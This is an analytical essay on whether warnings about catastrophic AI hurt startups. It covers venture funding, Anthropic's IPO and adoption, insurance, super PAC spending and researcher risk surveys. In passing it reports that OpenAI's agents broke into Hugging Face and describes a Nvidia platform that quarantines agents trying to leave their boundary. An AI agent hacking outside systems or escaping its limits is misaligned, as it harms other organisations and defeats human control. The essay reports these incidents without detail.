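The AI funding column exaggerates the latest jump because CB Insights must now count many more companies as AI companies. In mid-2025 it counted 2,772 AI deals for the first half of that year, but its 2026 figures imply more than 10,000 for the first nine months of 2025. Kommersant gives a safer comparison, in which AI funding in the first nine months of 2026 was 2.8 times as high as in the same months of 2025.

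AI's share of venture money is better evidence than the total, because interest rates and stock markets affect startups in every industry. That share rose from about 27 per cent when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 53 per cent in 2025 and 77 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026). The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, so definitions vary, but both figures are above half. Investors who were afraid of AI in particular would have moved money away from it.

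In January 2026, Jensen Huang complained that pessimism was scaring people away from investing in AI and said that 90 per cent of the messages were gloomy, TechSpot reported. AI companies raised a record $237.6 billion that quarter, according to CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026), more than CB Insights had counted for all of 2025.

Huang could still be right in a weaker sense, since investors might have put in $300 billion if there had been no warnings. But the warnings could also have attracted money, because an investor who hears that a technology is powerful enough to threaten humanity may conclude that it could be very profitable. The totals can't separate these effects, but they do rule out a general withdrawal of investment from AI.

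AI funding fell from $149.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third. Anthropic raised $65 billion of the second-quarter total in three rounds. Without those rounds, that total would have been about $85 billion, less than in the third quarter. The September warnings do not explain the drop, because most of the third quarter was over when Jacob Coxon resigned.

### What the giant rounds hide

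OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, together about a third of global venture funding. Other AI companies raised about $268 billion, roughly 50 per cent more than the entire AI industry had raised in the same months of 2025. But much of that went to other large companies. In the second quarter, rounds of at least $100 million made up 6 per cent of AI deals but 89 per cent of the money raised. The other 94 per cent of deals raised $17 billion.

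The number of AI deals fell by 21 per cent over the nine months, while deals in all other industries fell by about 16 per cent on the same figures, so most of the fall was common to startups in general. A critic of AI safety advocates could reasonably cite the fall in AI deals, but the advocates' warnings could explain at most the remaining five percentage points. The concentration of investment in large deals could also explain that difference, since a fund that puts $500 million into OpenAI has less left for seed rounds.

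American figures are more relevant to David Sacks's claim that a "state regulatory frenzy" was damaging startups. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) reports data from the research firm PitchBook on American rounds from seed to Series E, which cover most of a startup's life before it goes public. Investors closed about 4,700 such deals in the first nine months of 2026. That is little more than half the number in 2021, but the count reached its lowest point in 2024 and has grown each year since, so it was recovering while California and New York passed their frontier laws. The count covers all industries, so a fall in AI deals might not show, but a large fall would be surprising because AI attracts so much of the money.

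American founders do face a harder market for Series A rounds, which usually follow seed rounds. Seed deals have multiplied while the number of Series A deals has stayed about the same since early 2025. DataTribe, the investment firm that analysed the PitchBook data, says a startup once needed about $1 million in annual recurring revenue to raise a Series A and now needs closer to $3 million to raise a strong one.

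Advisers to founders give commercial reasons for the funding squeeze. The National Law Review blog post *Q3 2026* (2026) notes that 27 companies took about a third of the world's venture money that quarter, and advises founders to show steady demand and enough cash. The accounting firm KPMG found that the funding gap for seed and early-stage startups had widened as investors paid more attention to efficient spending and to their chances of selling their shares, according to UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). Neither article mentions safety rules or fear of catastrophe.

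Europe has stricter AI rules than America and much less AI investment. According to the OECD, EU companies received 6 per cent of the world's AI venture money in 2025 and American companies 75 per cent. But Europe trailed America in venture capital long before the AI Act, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. According to CB Insights, startups in Europe raised $31.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most since mid-2022, but that total includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

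### Does safety sell?

Anthropic is the main test of the claim that caution wins customers. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third.

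On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By 1 December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, slightly less than its $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

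On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). So a company can warn of catastrophe, promise to go slowly and still raise more money than any other company in history. This doesn't show that customers or investors chose it for those reasons.

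The usual measure of Anthropic's popularity with businesses comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Fewer than 1 per cent of those customers paid Anthropic in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). In April 2026, the month after the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4 per cent of customers paying Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paying OpenAI (Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026)). By October the shares were 44.8 per cent for Anthropic and 40.6 per cent for OpenAI.

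These percentages are easy to misread. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that Ramp's index counts how many firms pay a supplier, not how much they spend, and that Ramp's customers are mostly American. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of firms paid both companies in early 2026, twice as many as a year before. Ramp also revises its numbers. Its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) put OpenAI at 35.8 per cent for October 2025, but a later version of the index has 40.6 per cent for that month. Anyone who compared the old figure with the new one would think OpenAI had gained five points in a year when it had gained none.

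Some publishers of these figures have a stake in Anthropic. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025, from a survey of about 500 American decision-makers, that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on language models. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) lists Menlo among Anthropic's investors. Ramp's connection is less direct. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) names ten firms that have invested in both Ramp and Anthropic. However, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, often publishes bad news for Anthropic, and Anthropic's audited revenue supports the same conclusion as the survey and card data.

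### The case for coding

Anthropic's growth may owe much more to programming than to safety. The *Los Angeles Times* credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with helping the company overtake OpenAI. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The prospectus doesn't name them, but Freedom Bunker thinks they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both of which sell coding tools. VentureBeat had earlier reported that those two products brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when its annual run rate was $5 billion. Programmers choosing a coding tool can see at once whether the code works, but they can't easily find out how carefully the model's developer tested it for biological weapons risks.

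*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points in September 2026, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.25. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the details came out in August. If customers cared a lot about a supplier's safety record, OpenAI should have lost some. This is only a rough test, because Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Still, buyers seem to have responded more to the new model than to the breach.

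In May, Kharazian had listed three threats to Anthropic's lead: the cost of using its models, a run of outages and disappointing results, and a model update that made images much more expensive to process. The list did not include safety as a reason to stay or leave. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, although its reputation for caution hadn't changed.

"Safety" can also mean something a customer notices every day. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak account numbers, and research on controlling AI may help with both. Anthropic's safety work may therefore have improved its product, so coding ability and safety aren't completely separate explanations. But a bank that pays for reliability isn't paying to reduce the risk of extinction, and a startup can offer reliability without an opinion on that risk.

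In its prospectus, Anthropic describes safety as both an advantage and a danger. It tells investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company" to AI risk (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). It warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, and that rivals may not take similar measures (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also warns that its public positions on regulation and safety could bring "political backlash" (CNA, *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*).

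The filing's risk section is more than 90 pages long, but companies list every danger they can think of so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to sound normal. If he is right, Anthropic doubted that investors would pay extra for caution.

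Investors have been less keen on OpenAI. By 1 December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Its safety incidents may have put some investors off, but it also had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million. The difference in losses is enough to explain the weaker demand, even if investors had no preference for the more cautious company.

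A small company can learn only a little from this evidence. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after he left OpenAI, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so investors don't avoid a young lab just because it has "safe" in its name. But few founders have Sutskever's reputation, and investors may have been backing him rather than the idea.

### What stops businesses from buying

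Fear of AI could reduce startups' sales even if it doesn't worry investors. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data and finds that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, a share that has risen steadily since late 2022. Growth has slowed, and Kharazian thinks the market may be near "the top of the S-curve", the point where most firms likely to buy a product have already bought it.

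Many firms are still sensitive to the cost of the best models, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Businesses used more AI in August and September 2026 but hardly spent more on it, mainly because prices fell. Lower prices help application startups, which buy AI. Startups benefit more than most companies because the median venture-backed startup in Ramp's data spends $76 per employee a month on AI, more than ten times as much as the median private-equity-owned company.

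In early 2020, Ipsos surveyed 9,640 European businesses for the European Commission about obstacles to using AI. The most common were difficulty hiring people with the right skills, at 57 per cent, and the cost of buying AI, at 52 per cent. A third named liability for possible damage, and 29 per cent named regulatory obstacles. The survey predates ChatGPT and the AI Act, so the percentages have probably changed. People in this debate tend to combine liability and regulation, but the survey lists them separately. Firms worried about regulation may want fewer rules, whereas liability concerns may lead a firm to want clearer rules or a supplier that tests more.

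The US Census Bureau has found that businesses with no plans to use AI most often say it doesn't apply to what they do. That reason has little to do with how likely anyone thinks an AI catastrophe is, and a startup can address it by building a more useful product.

### Insurers and testing companies

Insurance matters to startups because large customers often refuse to sign contracts with small, uninsured suppliers. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude some losses from AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

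Insurers fear many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 startups, charges each of them $5,000 a year, and expects one in a hundred to claim $300,000. It collects $50 million and pays out $30 million. If 1,000 of those startups rent the same model and the model fails in a way that harms all their customers, the insurer must pay $300 million in one year. It can't solve this by signing up more startups, because many of them will rent the same model.

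This commercial cost of unreliable AI exists without any safety law. An excluded startup has to find special cover, promise to pay for damage itself, or lose the customer. Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. It warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too great to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Advocates have a good argument that better testing could make ordinary losses easier to predict and so easier to insure, but testing would not make insurers cover the end of civilisation.

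Some startups sell AI safety and security. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rune Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, raised $15 million in 2025 to test AI agents against a standard and insure those that pass. According to Help Net Security, AI security startups accounted for more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026, and most of them were working on securing AI agents. The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly, so some of the AI security deals replaced deals in other kinds of security.

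The British government counted 524 companies that sold AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024. Assurance means checking that a system does what its maker claims. These companies contributed about £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in assurance, and most of the rest also did other work, so a rule requiring assurance could send much of the resulting business to established consultancies.

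Startups already deal with a certificate of this kind. SOC 2 is an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and no general law requires it. Vanta, which sells help with the audit, claims in an advertisement in the newsletter *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) that nothing "kills a deal faster than showing up without a SOC 2". The advertisement also mentions a team of four that sold to a Fortune 500 company. Vanta profits from this belief, but a startup whose customers ask for SOC 2 is in much the same position as the startup in the earlier example that needed a test to sell to hospitals.

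### Asking the founders

The best-known survey of AI startups about regulation is European. In late 2022 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, and several national AI associations asked 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms about the EU's draft AI Act. Half of the startups thought the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and about 16 per cent were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. Of the 15 venture capital firms, 11 (73 per cent) expected European AI startups to become less competitive.

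A third of the startups thought their products would count as high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5 to 15 per cent. Either the Commission's estimate was too low, or founders overestimated how much of the law would apply to them, or startups with the most to lose were more likely to answer. The third possibility is a serious problem because the startups chose whether to take part and the organisers represented companies the law would affect.

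The questions were about one law, so the answers don't show whether founders worried more about the AI Act than about capital, computing power, talent or customers. Out of 100 founders, 60 might say that regulation concerns them, but perhaps five would name it as the thing most likely to close their company, and most would name running out of money. Both results would be accurate, but only the second would help show whether regulation is a major cause of failure.

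Researchers could contact the 113 companies again to find out how many of the 16 per cent actually moved, though some companies will have closed or changed their products before the high-risk duties begin.

No one seems to have surveyed founders about whether an investor or customer turned them down because of warnings about catastrophic AI. Huang's claim depends on such refusals, and researchers could ask about them fairly easily. They would also have to include founders whose companies had failed, because a survey of active startups would miss any that closed after the warnings scared off their investors.

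## Motives and money on both sides

Because there is little direct evidence about startups, people often argue about each other's motives instead. Critics say that those who warn of catastrophe want grants, customers or protection from competitors. Defenders usually answer that those who dismiss the danger sell chips or own shares in AI companies. Many of these interests are on the public record, as is much of the money each side spent on the 2026 elections.

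### The accusations against those who warn

In November 2025, a month after accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, David Sacks wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of organisations that rich effective altruists pay for. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Her map has hundreds of entries, from university laboratories to blogs. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The largest by far is Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

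Most of this money can't be called a publicity budget without more evidence. Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying the risk as well as reducing it, and Open Philanthropy has paid for a lot of technical research. The foundation told *Fortune* that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

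Still, funding can distort a debate without any plot or dishonesty. If a foundation mostly supports researchers who think the danger is serious, those researchers will have more time to write articles and testify to legislators than equally able colleagues who disagree. This is the strongest part of Weiss-Blatt's argument.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. In early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the polling firm Ipsos had already found figures of 78 and 35 per cent. So the gap is older than most of the campaigning he complains about, and American opinion became slightly more favourable between the two polls. Adelstein added that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the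 donors talk about.

Several of the donors also invested in Anthropic, an AI company, which is more awkward for them. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part, and Bankman-Fried's businesses put in about $500 million the following year. They could have profited from rules that protected Anthropic. However, some groups on Weiss-Blatt's map want a moratorium on advanced AI, which would have cost these investors a lot of money.

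Vice President Vance had raised a similar suspicion in his Paris speech of February 2025, when he asked whether the safety rules that large incumbents request are for the public's benefit or their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further in a CBS interview in September 2026. He put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and said it made no sense to him that AI leaders were claiming otherwise, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He also said he didn't know what their motives were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang was inferring bad faith because he found the claim absurd, but the people making it may not. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5 per cent chance.

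Huang guessed that they wanted to be "relieved of the laws we do have". Sacks's preference for product liability over an approval regime raises the same issue, since a company might welcome an official test if passing it kept customers from suing. The worry has some basis. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers this kind of advantage, but Amodei's proposals would leave companies' existing liability in place.

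Another accusation is that the warnings were advertising for Anthropic's stock-market listing, because investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". The timing fits, since Amodei called for a slowdown in September and the company listed in November. The accusation fits less well with the prospectus if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down the danger there, since the prospectus was written for investors. Altman's decision to put off OpenAI's listing is also hard to explain as a way to sell shares.

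Some of these people held their views before they founded AI companies. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing accidents in AI systems in 2016, while he was working at Google and five years before Anthropic was founded. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the danger to sell a product. They could still have exaggerated it since then, or come to favour precautions that suit their companies.

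Others have risked or given up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, and he kept the shares. Dan Hendrycks had a clearer conflict of interest. While the political arm of his Center for AI Safety was sponsoring SB 1047, he owned part of Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI safety and security tools. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the bill might bring the company customers.

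These actions are evidence that the two men mean what they say, but people can be sincere and wrong. David Karpf, a George Washington University professor who studies political communication and is very critical of the AI industry, thinks roughly that of people who predict catastrophe. If he is right, critics would do better to explain where the prediction goes wrong than to look for a hidden motive.

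### What those who dismiss the danger stand to lose

Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Huang has another commercial reason to dislike Anthropic's politics. When Anthropic (2026) announced a donation to an AI safeguards group in July, it also said it supported tighter export controls on advanced chips, and Nvidia would lose customers abroad under such controls. Anthropic has its own interest in another policy it listed, action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Rivals might copy Claude this way.

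Fear of AI can also increase sales of chips. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, notes that more protection against rogue AI agents would increase demand for them. On 28 September, about a week after the CBS interview, Nvidia launched a safety platform for agents. Part of it runs on Nvidia processors and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its software boundary. The company said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. Nvidia therefore profits from worry about agents that hack other companies, but would lose money if worry led governments to limit training. Huang's opinions fit these interests, since he calls AI safety "paramount" and talk of extinction nonsense, but they could also be an engineer's honest conclusions.

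*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI while advising the president on the subject. He rejected the newspaper's suggestion that he was using his position for his own benefit.

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many startups, so it has good reason to notice rules that hurt them. But it has also invested in OpenAI, so when it opposes a law that covers only frontier developers, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the small companies in its portfolio or the very large one. On both sides, people's financial interests may also have come from their beliefs. Someone who has believed for years that software improves people's lives will tend to invest in software companies, and may be optimistic about AI for the same reason. Similarly, someone who fears AI will tend to fund or join a safety group.

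### Two election funds

American super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It was partly meant to counter calls for regulation from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Fortune (2025). The network wants light regulation and one national standard. Its rival, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards.

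The donations in the table come from Anthropic's announcement and from campaign filings reported in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, $25 million; Horowitz, $25 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, for education and policy work only |
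| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million. Of this, $75 million came from the investors Andreessen and Horowitz and from the Brockmans, one of whom is president of a frontier developer. Startups gave very little, including $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company. The network's size therefore doesn't measure its support among founders, who may agree with it but have no money to spare.

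Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, a non-profit in the Public First network, on condition that it not be used to influence elections. A restricted gift can still help a campaign by freeing other money for advertisements about candidates. Public First Action also has other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given only $20 million of the $80 million the group said it had raised by then. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

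The public can't see all of the money on either side, because non-profits don't have to name their donors. NOTUS explains that these groups can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns. It also does "grassroots" organising, a word put in quotation marks by Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending. Critics complain that AI safety groups pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, openly advertises funding for creators who make videos and podcasts about AI, but viewers still rely on the creators to say who paid for a video.

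The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. The industry network, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and the safety network, Public First, spent about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

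That victory hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees were so angry about it that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, another backer, said through a spokesman that he regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin report that the group received no new donations in the third quarter. Meanwhile, safety groups were raising more. Guardrails Alliance spent over a million dollars against candidates Leading the Future supported.

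Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This makes Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 less impressive. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning each and eight with a 25 per cent chance each could expect 40 wins even if its money didn't change a single vote. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

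In close races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Its Republican arm and an allied group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that Trump had carried by 18. Leading the Future also spent about half a million dollars each on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost.

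Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, so two of the country's best-known AI legislators are going to Congress. But the Republicans it backed also did badly. It spent $857,000 on Scott Singer in one Florida district, and he lost to a Democrat on whom Leading the Future had spent $260,000.

Winning candidates don't always take the positions their donors hoped for. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Both networks may gain more from access to politicians than from influencing elections. Blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, so even a few friendly senators are useful to a group that wants less regulation.

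### What the voters decided

The two networks' records in November are weak evidence of voters' opinions of AI policy. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that many people were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. If voters had mainly been choosing between strict and light AI rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done much better than those backed by Leading the Future.

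Ballot measures are more informative because voters decide one subject at a time, with no party's name attached. Voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates their importance, since a voter can call several issues a major factor and may have chosen a party months before.

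The industry clearly has a problem with public opinion, but someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or water use without having any opinion about the risk of extinction from AI. Andrews campaigned on children's safety online and phone-free schools. None of these votes was about startups, and a voter who dislikes data centres might be happy for a small company to sell software to the local hospital. Researchers could learn more by checking whether candidates who promised AI safeguards did better than others from the same party in similar districts. This would remove much of the effect of the national swing against Republicans.

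### When a motive should matter

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Adelstein makes this point about the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map, arguing that the fact that some rich people take a risk seriously isn't evidence against it. Likewise, Huang's financial interest in sales isn't evidence that a catastrophe is more likely.

A motive can still change how strong a statement is as evidence. Suppose there seems to be a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and an engineer who has tested it says that it is. If she would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, her warning raises the chance to 50 per cent. Suppose instead that she sells safety tests, and would still warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models but also about 60 per cent of safe ones. Her warning then raises the chance only to about 14 per cent. If she would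 warn about safe models as often as dangerous ones, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Her motive can make her warning worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to think the model is safer than it seemed before she spoke.

A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. If the engineer would lose her bonus by speaking up, she might warn about only half of all dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones. Her warning would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous to about 74 per cent. Similarly, we learn very little from the reassurance of someone who would offer it whatever the facts were, but a lot from the reassurance of someone who earns a living by finding faults.

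By this reasoning, motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word, and much less when anyone can check the claim. When Amodei says what an unreleased model may soon be able to do, his company's interests are a good reason for caution. So are a founder's interests when he says a law will make him leave the country. But anyone can read SB 53's exemption for small companies, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting the law, and Sacks's investments don't make his reading of the draft in Congress wrong. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would make some of his own claims easier to check, if they could publish findings Anthropic didn't like.

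## Whether "doomer" is a fair description

People who use the word "doomer" can defend it as a plain name for a real group. Some think it suits beliefs that nobody can test, or that alarm does enough damage to justify a blunt name. Most of the people it describes dislike it. They complain that it treats a forecast as a personality trait, and that it groups someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe with someone who sees a 90 per cent chance. Surveys and experiments can settle parts of this argument, such as how common the beliefs are.

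### What AI researchers and the public believe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies.

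The survey asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves outsiders with no consensus to defer to.

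Because the response rate was low, the 51 per cent is a good estimate only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Roughly 760 people gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, which is equal to only 4 per cent of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. Worried researchers may have been keener to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at frontier companies, which now publish less of their research.

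The survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way AI Impacts framed its question about extinction in the 2023 round. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 38 to 51 per cent of researchers in that round put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the version of the question. The wording made a noticeable difference, but many researchers were worried under every version.

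Answers to other questions have depended much more on the wording. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* mentions a 2023 survey in which a change of wording altered estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. A change of that size would turn 5 per cent into one in 15 million. A p(doom) from a survey is therefore best read as a rough sign of how worried people are.

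The same surveys show that the field divides poorly into doomers and optimists. In 2023, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents were optimists with a p(doom) of at least 5 per cent.

A high estimate also did not always come with a wish to slow down. In the latest survey, 34 per cent of researchers felt most optimistic about a slower pace of development over the next five years, 34 per cent about a faster one and 29 per cent about the current one. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was among the 51 per cent with a p(doom) of at least 10 per cent, a third of that group would not have preferred it. More researchers worried about deepfakes and other false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with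 badly chosen goals (46 per cent). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

Opinion may have changed since the agents' attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Because the sample was small, each figure could be off by ten points by chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, perhaps the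 same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Some alarming figures concern events much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Their definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

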